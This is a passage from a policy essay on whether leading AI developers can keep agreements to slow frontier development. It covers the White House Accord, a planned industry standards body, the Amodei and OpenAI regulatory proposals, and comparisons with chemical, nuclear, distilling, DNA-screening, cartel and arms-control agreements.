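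Membership was also undecided. 李 reports that the planners did not expect to include Meta or most developers of open models in the first round of assessments, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Candidates for senior posts included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. The planners had not yet approached every candidate.

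The new body is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. Most firms that sell securities to the public must belong to FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. FINRA can fine or expel its members, and a broker it expels generally loses its business with the public. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the AI companies had not said what enforcement powers their body would have. Without a law requiring membership, a developer could leave the body and continue training models.

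By early December there was no public sign that the body had launched or settled its membership. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, which the same three companies and Microsoft founded in 2023, told The Information that companies sometimes respond to public worry by creating another organisation. The new body could be more useful than such a response if it gives rivals a common definition of a breach, but in September that was still only a plan.

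### The White House Accord

The six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX. Five sent their chief executives, and OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman. Trump signed it too. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, which sets out four layers of controls and audits:

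| Layer | What each company promises |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and to ensure that they do not enter technical systems in unintended ways |
| Internal team | To have its own staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | To have an independent assessor check whether the controls work |
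| Board committee | To have independent directors receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. They accepted that turning the four layers into law might eventually make sense, but promised to implement them whether or not that happens.

The Accord contains no penalties, sets no limit on the pace of development, and names no test result that would require a company to stop. It also has no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Trump called the Accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

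The Accord is mainly an agreement about how companies manage their own risks, so a company could keep every promise in it while still racing its rivals. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord could still cause delays, because companies have promised to fix any faults they find in their controls, and that may mean interrupting a training run.

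These modest terms, "shallow" in the sense used by Downs and colleagues, may explain why so many companies accepted the Accord. Zuckerberg had rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wanted each company to be responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The Accord begins with much the same principle, and Zuckerberg called it "a significant positive step", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). He and Huang, who had both opposed a new regulator, signed the Accord.

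The original text had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the following dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, takes from a White House statement:

| Deadline | What each company is due to have done |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engaged an outside auditor, and published a plan and timetable for its technical controls |
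| End of January 2027 | Adopted minimum standards for those controls and tried to convene independent directors to examine whether it is keeping the Accord |

The dates make the Accord easier to check, since it is clear whether a company has an auditor on 31 December. But they cover only the first steps. The Accord sets no deadline for auditors to finish their work, and each company can write its own minimum standards. The last commitment is weaker still. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" have the board committees meet.

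The audits will also do little to shorten the detection lag, the time rivals take to learn of a defection. An auditor will examine whether a company's controls work, not how fast its capabilities are growing, and will report to that company's board. Rivals will learn only what the company or the auditor makes public.

Developers signed two other joint texts that autumn. In November OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised mechanisms for shutting down their systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, objected that the text lacked enforcement power.

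On 4 December, King Charles III presented the Dumfries House Principles to executives from several AI companies. The principles state that developers and those who deploy AI should share responsibility for foreseeable harm. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) says that the industry backs the principles but that they are not intended to shape future regulation.

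### Could a broken promise count as deception?

A company that breaks the Accord might still face a penalty under consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. To win a case, the FTC must show that a company made a claim that was likely to mislead reasonable customers and affect their decisions, but it doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. The agency has often used this law against companies that broke their own privacy policies.

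If an AI company told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls when it had never hired one, the claim would be specific, false and likely to matter to a business choosing a model. A claim to have "robust" controls would be much harder to disprove. A company can also withdraw a promise openly, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which gives customers less reason to feel misled.

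Even a successful case may cost the company little. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive act, but it can obtain an order forbidding further deception and seek fines if the company breaks it. Facebook's 2012 settlement with the agency over broken privacy promises included no fine, and the company paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. A seven-year delay is far too long when the leading AI companies are often only months apart.

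In the constructed example, a commercial developer with L = 10 gains 2.4 by racing alone, so an order that barely reduces that gain would not deter it. State officials and customers can bring their own cases under state law, and some of those laws allow damages. But customers would often have to show that the broken promise harmed them, which is difficult if the model they bought worked well.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice-chair of the task force that agreed on the December dates. He knows what the companies promised, but suing them would amount to admitting that the administration's own agreement had failed. More basically, deception law can hold a company only to what it has claimed. No company promised in the Accord to slow down, so racing would not make its signature deceptive.

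### The proposals of 30 November

Anthropic and OpenAI both published more detailed ideas on 30 November. In the second part of his essay, Amodei proposed a federal law based on five principles, which would apply only to the companies at the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details:

| Principle | What the law would do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Make companies assess a new frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally, and report serious incidents |
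| Testing and auditing | Have agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and let regulators block training, internal use or release |
| Embedded evaluators | Require every frontier company to admit them |
| Speed limit | Impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before a much more capable model helps to develop the next one |
| Pacing | Block models that pass set capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety |

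The wait would not apply to safety work. It is meant to keep people involved in a process that could otherwise run from one model to the next without them. Amodei preferred capability thresholds to a cap on computing power and wanted an agency such as CAISI to set them, but he did not say what the thresholds should be.

He also argued that self-regulation was not enough, because one company ignoring the rules could endanger everyone. Assurance games with many players have this weakness. A law would reassure a careful company that its rivals must be careful too. Anthropic's own steps, including its 14-day version of the wait, are weaker than the law it wants, and Amodei called them experiments rather than permanent commitments.

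The proposal drew criticism from opposite sides. Representative Greg Casar replied that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to do so, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough* (2026). Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei had said nothing about how to control the officials who would hold an AI kill switch. He also argued that such rules would let established companies shut out newcomers, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

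Amodei would keep some checks on a federal regulator by letting states set stricter rules and keeping companies liable for harm. Mowshowitz stresses that Amodei meant the five principles as a minimum. None of the principles had become law by early December, but they may have a better chance after Democrats take control of Congress in January.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, proposes standards that developers would share. One would limit how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, though the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. This goes further than ordinary safety testing because it would restrict even a perfectly aligned system if people could no longer control it. Another would require developers to show that they had adequate safeguards before their models passed each capability threshold.

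OpenAI favours setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. But the proposal does not specify where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Altman called it a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot (quoted in NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026).

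OpenAI also wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over the future. This is its strongest statement about restraint, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether a system threatened that control. Its commitment to publish its perplexity scores over time is smaller but more useful, because rivals can see whether OpenAI keeps it. The company complained that it had to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed similar standards. If all of them published comparable scores, each would know a little more about the others.

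Both proposals would let developers pass a threshold only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. Amodei's plan has an enforcer but no measure. A law could in principle combine it with the candidate measure in OpenAI's plan, which has no enforcer, if that measure turned out to be reliable.

### An earlier design with more of the details

A restraint agreement has to specify what triggers restraint, how to measure it, who checks, what the penalty for a breach is and how long the restraint lasts. Alaga and Schuett had already answered most of these questions in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), which proposed the scheme that Felstead later examined. Under this scheme, when one developer's model fails a test, the others pause similar work too, and they resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

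The paper offers four versions of the scheme. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with one another, or hire a single auditor to test all their models. In the fourth version, a law would require them to test and pause. The following table applies the five questions to this scheme and to the plans of 2026.

| Plan | Trigger | Measure | Who checks | Cost of a breach | Duration |
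|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards body | Undecided | Standards it has yet to write | Certified auditors, perhaps the body itself | Undecided | Undecided |
| The Accord | None | Each company's own standards | An auditor that the company hires, and its board | None stated | No end date |
| Amodei's law | Use of a much more capable model in AI research, or crossing a threshold without enough safety progress | Tests and thresholds that an agency would set | Agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Regulators could block the model | At least 60 to 90 days for the research wait; otherwise until safety catches up |
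| OpenAI's proposal | Reaching a capability threshold | Perplexity and other tests | Not stated | Not stated | Until the developer shows adequate safeguards |
| Coordinated pausing | A model fails tests for dangerous capabilities | A set of tests | Evaluators, or a shared auditor | Public criticism, breach of contract or legal penalties, depending on the version | Until developers meet safety thresholds |

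The most important difference is that under coordinated pausing, when one company's model fails a test, its rivals stop work too. Under the other plans, that company may have to stop while its competitors continue. The pressure on staff to find a model safe, which Karnofsky described, should be weaker if a bad result also delays rivals, but it would not disappear, because the company would still have to delay its own product.

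The 2023 scheme also depends on clear test results, which Anthropic has since found hard to get for biological knowledge. Developers would have to agree on how closely their work must resemble the failed model before they stop that work. A narrow definition of similarity would leave rivals free to race, while a broad one could let a careless company's failure halt much safer research. Versions of the scheme in which the companies agree among themselves carry the antitrust risks that Felstead describes.

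### Has development slowed since September?

Developers kept releasing models after the September endorsements. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. According to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI kept launching frontier models and said they meant to slow their work, not stop it. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models released by Google between mid-October and 18 November.

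These releases do not prove that the companies ignored their own calls to slow down. Much of the work on a model released in October was probably finished before 12 September. A company can also sell several versions of one underlying model, so a busy month of launches may reflect little new progress. By Altman's definition, companies that release models frequently are still pacing if they would otherwise have released more.

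The evidence of delays in training is better, but it comes from only two of the six signatories. OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models for part of September, and Anthropic postponed its next large training run until January. Freedom Bunker also reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. If these delays matter, most of their effect will appear in 2027.

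A company can delay a run without slowing its overall progress. Claude already writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems. If AI keeps making research faster, a company could pause for six weeks and still advance more that year than the year before.

To measure a slowdown, outsiders would need comparable capability scores from before and after September, along with the dates of the main training runs. OpenAI's perplexity scores could provide some of this data, but only for OpenAI. Even then, a slower rise in capability scores might reflect a failed experiment or a shortage of computing power. Public evidence up to early December shows that two developers delayed particular pieces of work, but not whether frontier development as a whole has slowed.

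## Which agreements between competitors in other industries lasted?

The AI developers' promises are only months old, but competitors in other industries have kept and broken similar ones for decades. Some of those agreements lasted because they worked, and others because they required so little that no member had a reason to leave.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so no company could repair its reputation alone. In October 1989 the main American trade association therefore adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

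The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called its approach to enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

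King and Lenox tested whether members became cleaner than other firms. They used government data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 at 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and predicted each plant's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry. They counted a plant as dirty if it emitted more than predicted and clean if it emitted less.

Large firms, well-known firms and firms with dirty plants were more likely to be members, as one would expect if some joined for the programme's good name. After 1990, members also improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was small, at about 6 percent of a standard deviation a year, and it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared each firm with itself over time. Few firms joined or left in those years, so there was little data for that second test. The study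 therefore gives only weak evidence that the programme made members worse, and no evidence that it made them better.

Emissions fell by nearly half across the whole industry over the period, so comparing only members' emissions before and after 1990 could have made the programme look like a success.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt more directly with the problem that members already differ from non-members before they join. Their data covered 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. They looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. For example, if Dow Chemical faces local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey, it may find membership more worthwhile, and if it joins, all its plants count as members. But that pressure should not directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits,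 so any difference there can be attributed to the programme.

They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase equals roughly four years of lost progress. The size of the effect is uncertain. Their earlier working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered fewer plants and found no clear change on average. Only some of its calculations showed an increase in air pollution per employee, of 7 to 9 percent. The method also fails if a company that learns to clean up one plant uses the same technique at its others. Still, neither version found that the average member polluted less.

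The programme did much better on accidents than on pollution. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. A different statistical method gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The programme may have done better on accidents because an explosion stops production and makes the news, so a company has its own reasons to prevent one and welcomes its competitors' advice. Cutting routine emissions costs money, and few outsiders notice. If AI developers are similar, a joint programme could help them prevent dramatic incidents like the Hugging Face breach without slowing them down.

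Responsible Care still exists. From 2005 it required all participants to obtain independent certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. The association took about 15 years to introduce this requirement, and until then companies could use the programme's name without an outside check. King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that his research with Lenox had helped to improve the programme.

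### The nuclear plants that inspected one another

In March 1979, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. In October, a presidential commission called for stricter government rules and said the industry should also set and police its own standards. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December.

The best description of how INPO works comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied it as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, INPO sent a team of about 20 people to each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks on site and several more weeks on preparation and review.

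INPO then graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 led to a shutdown, but no site had received one since the late 1980s.

Utilities faced financial pressure as well as embarrassment. They jointly owned an insurer that covered damage to their plants and charged less for plants with good grades. No utility had left INPO. One that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and would probably have lost its cover.

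GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, stresses that INPO had no legal authority over the plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had that authority and could close them. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems in December 1984, including employees asleep at work. Repeated letters and meetings did not fix the problems. The NRC then ordered a shutdown, an industry panel convened by INPO condemned the owner's recovery plan, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs. Other utilities took INPO much more seriously afterwards. But the process took more than three years, long enough for an AI developer to train several generations of models.

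The title of *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, refers to why the utilities accepted all this. After Three Mile Island, each utility knew that an accident at the worst-run plant could turn the public and the government against every plant in the country, so even a well-run utility had a direct interest in how the others ran theirs. The Price-Anderson Act reinforced this interest through what the blogger Jack Devanney calls a "suicide pact", which requires all reactor owners to contribute if an accident causes more damage than the plant owner's liability insurance covers.

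Before the accident, the utilities were about as disunited as AI companies are now. Industry officials later recalled that each had behaved like an island. So competitors don't need a long history of cooperation to form a lasting agreement, although it took a meltdown to get these utilities to cooperate.

The plants became safer. The oil spill commission reports fewer emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in the rate of radiation accidents since the 1980s. It is unclear how much INPO contributed, because the NRC also tightened its rules, operators gained experience, and every utility belonged to INPO, which left no comparison group. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether an inspector paid by the industry can be impartial.

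INPO keeps its reports confidential, arguing that plant staff would be less open if the public could read them. This can leave the public worse informed. GAO found that over two years the NRC had held back about 12 of its own public safety notices because INPO had already warned the industry. Although the NRC made INPO effective, it also relied on INPO in place of some of its own work. In the early 1980s it had cut one type of special inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work.

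Oil executives and regulators told the commission that copying INPO would be difficult because the oil industry used more varied technology and companies feared that inspectors from rivals would see their trade secrets. AI developers have the same worry. Nuclear utilities also had less to lose by sharing safety procedures, because most sold electricity at regulated prices to customers who had no other supplier.

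### The distillers' broadcast ban

In 1936, American distillers agreed not to advertise on radio, and in 1948 they extended the ban to television. Prohibition had ended only in 1933, and they wanted to calm people who still opposed alcohol. A spokeswoman for their trade association, the Distilled Spirits Council, said the distillers were on "shaky political ground" and offered the ban as an olive branch (*Furor Brewing Over Seagram Plan for More TV Liquor Ads*, The Christian Science Monitor). The ban may also have saved them money, since none had to match a competitor's commercials.

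Liquor companies' agreement not to advertise on the air lasted about 60 years on radio and 48 on television, without any fines. A breach was easy to notice because advertising is useless unless people see it. Even so, the Los Angeles Times' *Hard-Liquor Firms Urged to Stay on Wagon* (1996) reports that Allied Domecq had been advertising brandy on Spanish-language channels for five years when Seagram broke the ban. Allied Domecq's breach was aimed at a small part of the market and did not end the agreement.

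The main threat came from brewers and winemakers, who had never joined the ban. According to Hemphill's *Harmonizing Alcohol Ads* (1998), the distillers' share of the alcohol market fell from 44 to 29 percent between 1970 and 1995, while beer's rose from 45 to 59 percent. Changing tastes and stricter attitudes to drink-driving probably explain much of the decline, but the distillers blamed the ban as well. In 1995 Seagram's executives wrote a 27-page plan to return to broadcasting quietly, through cable and local stations. The company's first commercial ran on cable in March 1996, and in June a station in Corpus Christi, Texas, began showing it too.

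Other distillers soon followed. In November the council's board, whose members sold about 90 percent of the country's spirits, voted unanimously to end the ban. Threatening to end the agreement could no longer deter anyone, because the distillers did not want to keep it.

The threat of a law had also weakened. President Clinton urged the companies to restore the ban, and a congressman proposed making it compulsory. But in May 1996 the Supreme Court had struck down a state's ban on advertising liquor prices, so a general ban on liquor commercials was unlikely to survive in court. In July 1997 the Federal Communications Commission split two to two on whether to investigate.

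The commercials still did not become widespread at once, because ABC, CBS and Fox refused to show them. Brewers had spent $626 million on television advertising in 1995, and the Los Angeles Times suggested that the networks feared a backlash that could threaten that spending. Restraint outlasted the agreement for a time because other companies controlled access to viewers. The nearest equivalent for AI developers would be their suppliers of chips and computing power, but those suppliers have an incentive to oppose restraint because they earn more when developers train more.

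The distillers have kept other advertising rules, which a review board applies. According to the council's *Semi Annual Code Report July 2005 December 2005*, members had complied with every board decision over the decades. This record is consistent with Seagram's breach of the ban because it counts only how members responded after a complaint, and because members can vote to drop a rule that has become too expensive.

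### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories can order custom DNA, and a customer with bad intentions could order parts of a dangerous virus. In 2006 a reporter from *The Guardian* had a piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat. In 2009 five large manufacturers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. They agreed to check each gene order against a database of regulated pathogens and to check the customer.

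In *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium's launch statement, one founder said the companies had consulted the FBI and other agencies for more than three years. The companies had several motives. None wanted to help a terrorist, an attack using one company's DNA would have hurt them all, and a common standard could influence any rules the government wrote later.

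By 2022 the consortium had 23 members, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). When a company joined, it had to show that it could screen orders, but nobody was required to test it again, so a member could become careless without the others noticing. The shared protocol also focused on whole genes, although a skilled customer can assemble genes from shorter strands.

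Screening takes up members' staff time, causes delays and loses them orders. Jason Gammack, a DNA company executive, complains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a competitor that skips screening may win the orders a careful company turns away. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) notes that free software has lowered the cost of screening, but software cannot decide whether a suspicious customer has a good reason for an order.

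The consortium represents roughly 80 percent of the industry, according to IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*. That coverage would serve a price cartel well, but it is less reassuring for screening, because a determined buyer needs only one supplier that doesn't screen orders. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan by the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio that therefore counts companies instead of market share. The plan aims for more than 80 percent of providers to screen by 2030, and for 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also recommends keeping some uncertainty about which providers might miss an order, so that a criminal can't pick the weakest.

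The consortium still exists after 17 years, and its members complain that it can't do enough. Many now want a law. A new American policy covers federally funded research but not other customers, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes a bill introduced in January that would require gene synthesis companies to screen. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, reports similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. She also thinks American rules could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign companies want to sell in the United States.

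The voluntary system made such laws easier to write because companies had already shown that screening was practical. The standards AI developers agree on now may likewise become the basis for a statute. But DNA companies began screening in 2009, and Congress has still not required it.

### How long price cartels last

Economists have studied hundreds of cartels, whose members agree to fix prices or divide markets. Cartels have a worse purpose than the other agreements here, but their members face the same temptation to cheat. Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow's 2006 review, *What Determines Cartel Success?*, found that cartels lasted about five years on average across the studies, though many collapsed within a year and others survived for decades.

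The cartels that lasted tended to have an organisation that could monitor members and renegotiate terms. Cheating ended some cartels, but less often than the theory might suggest. The bigger problems were new competitors, attracted by the high prices, and market changes that made the original terms unfair to some members. For example, a firm that had built a larger factory would demand a larger quota, and the others would refuse.

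Levenstein and Suslow's later study of international cartels, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), found that cartels with a plan for compensating members were less likely to collapse. Under such a plan, a firm that sold more than its share might buy goods from one that sold less. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break down. Retaliation may not have caused the breakdowns, since a cartel that has to use it is already in trouble. But the finding suggests that members are better off settling disputes before anyone has to carry out a threat.

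AI developers may need to renegotiate even more than cement or steel producers do, because a safety threshold could become obsolete within months. An agreement with rules for how and when to revise its limits should therefore last longer than one with a single fixed limit.

### How AI developers compare

The next table sets out the features that might explain why some of these agreements lasted or worked better than others.

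| Agreement | How long it held | Does one member's failure hurt the others? | How members learn of a breach | Main penalty | Who stayed outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Since 1989 | Yes, through the industry's reputation | Companies' own reports at first, outside certification later | Pressure from other members | Most chemical firms, many of them small |
| INPO | Since 1979 | Yes, severely | Inspection every two years | Embarrassment, dearer insurance, closure by the regulator | No utility |
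| Distillers' ban | 1936 to 1996 | Partly, through the threat of a law | They see or hear the advertisement | Public criticism | Brewers and winemakers |
| DNA screening | Since 2009 | Yes, if an attack occurs | Often they don't | No legal penalty for most orders | Perhaps a fifth of the industry |
| Price cartels | About five years on average | Usually not | Sales figures and customers' reports | Price wars or compensation | New entrants |

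**Shared damage** is the feature AI developers most clearly have, as Anthropic's warning to investors about a backlash suggests. But the effect is weaker than it was for nuclear utilities, because a smaller accident at one AI company may send its customers to its rivals. An accident at one company harms the others only when it is serious enough to frighten people away from the whole technology.

**Quick detection** depends on what AI developers agree to limit. A rival's new product is as easy to see as a whisky commercial. A training run, or a new model that only the company's researchers use, is hard to detect, like a DNA order that nobody checked, and even Anthropic's summer pause stayed hidden for weeks.

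AI developers are weakest on **sanctions**, which the Accord lacks and the planned standards body has yet to define. INPO also lacked legal powers, but it could rely on an insurer and a regulator that had them. An AI company can train a model without insurance or a federal licence. If large customers or insurers required a certificate from the standards body, a company that lost its certificate could also lose business or coverage. But a certificate for safety controls would do little to enforce a limit on speed.

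State laws and a new Congress pose an outside threat to AI developers, but that threat may not last. The distillers kept their promise while they feared a law and gave it up when a law looked less likely. DuPont did much the same with its research on CFC substitutes. If AI developers behave the same way, they will cooperate most just before a law passes and least once a bill has failed.

The number of entrants is harder to judge. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, which makes an agreement easier to keep. But developers of open models are only months behind, and they could gain on the leaders as brewers gained on the distillers. An agreement among the leaders would then last only as long as they were willing to let their lead shrink.

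The table doesn't show how much each agreement required companies to give up. DNA companies gave up a small share of their orders, and a chemical company could satisfy Responsible Care without cutting its emissions much. This fits the argument by Downs and colleagues that shallow agreements survive easily. The distillers gave up much more, and their ban ended when the sacrifice became too great. A promise to slow down AI research would require a sacrifice closer to the distillers', and that sacrifice would grow much faster than theirs did.

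### Why these comparisons are weak evidence

The five cases can't show how often rivals who want restraint manage to agree on it. Companies choose whether to make an agreement, so industries that have one already differed from those that don't. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations impose environmental codes only where the public thinks an industry is unsafe or can't control itself. An industry that stayed out of trouble had no need for a code. Another may have tried to agree and failed in private, leaving no record.

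Another problem with the cartel figures is that many cartels are known only because the authorities caught them. If investigators found a tenth of all active cartels each year, they would catch about 65 percent of those that would otherwise last ten years, but only 10 percent of those that would last one year. Long-lived cartels would then be heavily over-represented. Discovery also ends some cartels early, so the true average could be higher or lower than five years.

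Selection also happens within industries. King and Lenox found that dirtier firms were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, which is why Gamper-Rabindran and Finger took such care to find comparable plants. Those plants existed only because many chemical firms stayed out. In the nuclear industry every company joined, and if every leading AI developer joins the standards body, researchers will have no similar company outside it to compare the members with.

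Finally, five cases are too few to separate the effects of these features. INPO is the most encouraging example, but it combined shared damage, regular inspection, real penalties, a powerful regulator and almost no new entrants. Its members also hardly competed for customers. If that was the main reason it worked, AI developers could copy its other features and still race.

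## Can compliance be checked without exposing secrets?

INPO could bring engineers from one nuclear utility into another's plant because the utilities hardly competed and had few secrets worth stealing. Military rivals have many such secrets, and an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating may also show the inspectors where their opponent is weak. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this risk is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons.

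### The trade-off between transparency and security

Arming is expensive, so two rivals could both gain by agreeing on the balance of power they would otherwise reach through an arms race. Coe and Vaynman find that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for why rivals don't agree, is incomplete, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can open its bases and factories. With enough access, inspectors would notice cheating at once and neither side would need to trust the other.

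In their model, one state decides whether to arm and whether to admit inspectors, and the other can respond by going to war or by arming too. An agreement must meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that the chance of detection must be high enough to deter the first state from cheating. The security requirement is that inspections must not reveal so much that the second state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

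If spies and satellites can detect cheating well enough, states can agree on a limit without inspections. If they can't, states can still agree on a limit with inspections, as long as the inspections reveal little beyond whether a state is complying. In the model, such a deal is possible no matter how tempting it is to cheat. But if inspections reveal too much, no level of access lets states detect cheating without exposing their secrets.

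The constructed example shows this for two developers with L = 0 and a discount factor of 0.9. A secret defector earns 14 in each period until the other developer finds out, after which both race. Holding back is at least as good as defecting if inspectors have at least an 11 percent chance of catching a defector in each period. But if the inspections also reveal training methods that would earn the other developer more than about 3.6 extra per period in a later race, that developer will break the agreement. The table assumes that more thorough inspections reveal proportionally more.

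| Value of the secrets revealed for every 10 percentage points of detection | Lowest chance of detection that deters cheating | Highest chance that is safe for the inspected developer | Can they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per period | 11% | 36% | Yes |
| 2 per period | 11% | 18% | Yes |
| 4 per period | 11% | 9% | No |

Some secrets are harder to protect during an inspection than others. An evaluator can test a model on the company's own computers without taking a copy of its weights. Training methods are harder to protect, because an inspector may have to understand why a model improved to judge whether the company broke a limit, and can remember the answer after leaving. Plans are sensitive too, because a rival that knew when the company meant to resume training could time its own run to finish first.

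Refusing an inspection can also look like guilt. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. Likewise, a developer may keep evaluators away from its training code to protect a method, and its rivals may suspect a secret training run.

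A narrower inspection can sometimes verify compliance without exposing secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not accept them at its own factories. The 1987 treaty provided for a sensor at a Soviet missile factory to detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

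### Two treaties without inspectors

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty. It set the relative size of their battleship fleets at roughly 5:5:3:1.75:1.75, limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and stopped most battleship construction for ten years. The signatories scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships.

The treaty needed no inspectors, because a battleship took years to build in an open shipyard. Coe and Vaynman quote the British Admiralty's view that "it would not be long" before it heard of a new one. Spies could miss a small excess in tonnage, but that mattered little. The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces, since a factory that made civilian aircraft could soon make bombers. Inspectors could have checked, but Britain did not want them to see how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

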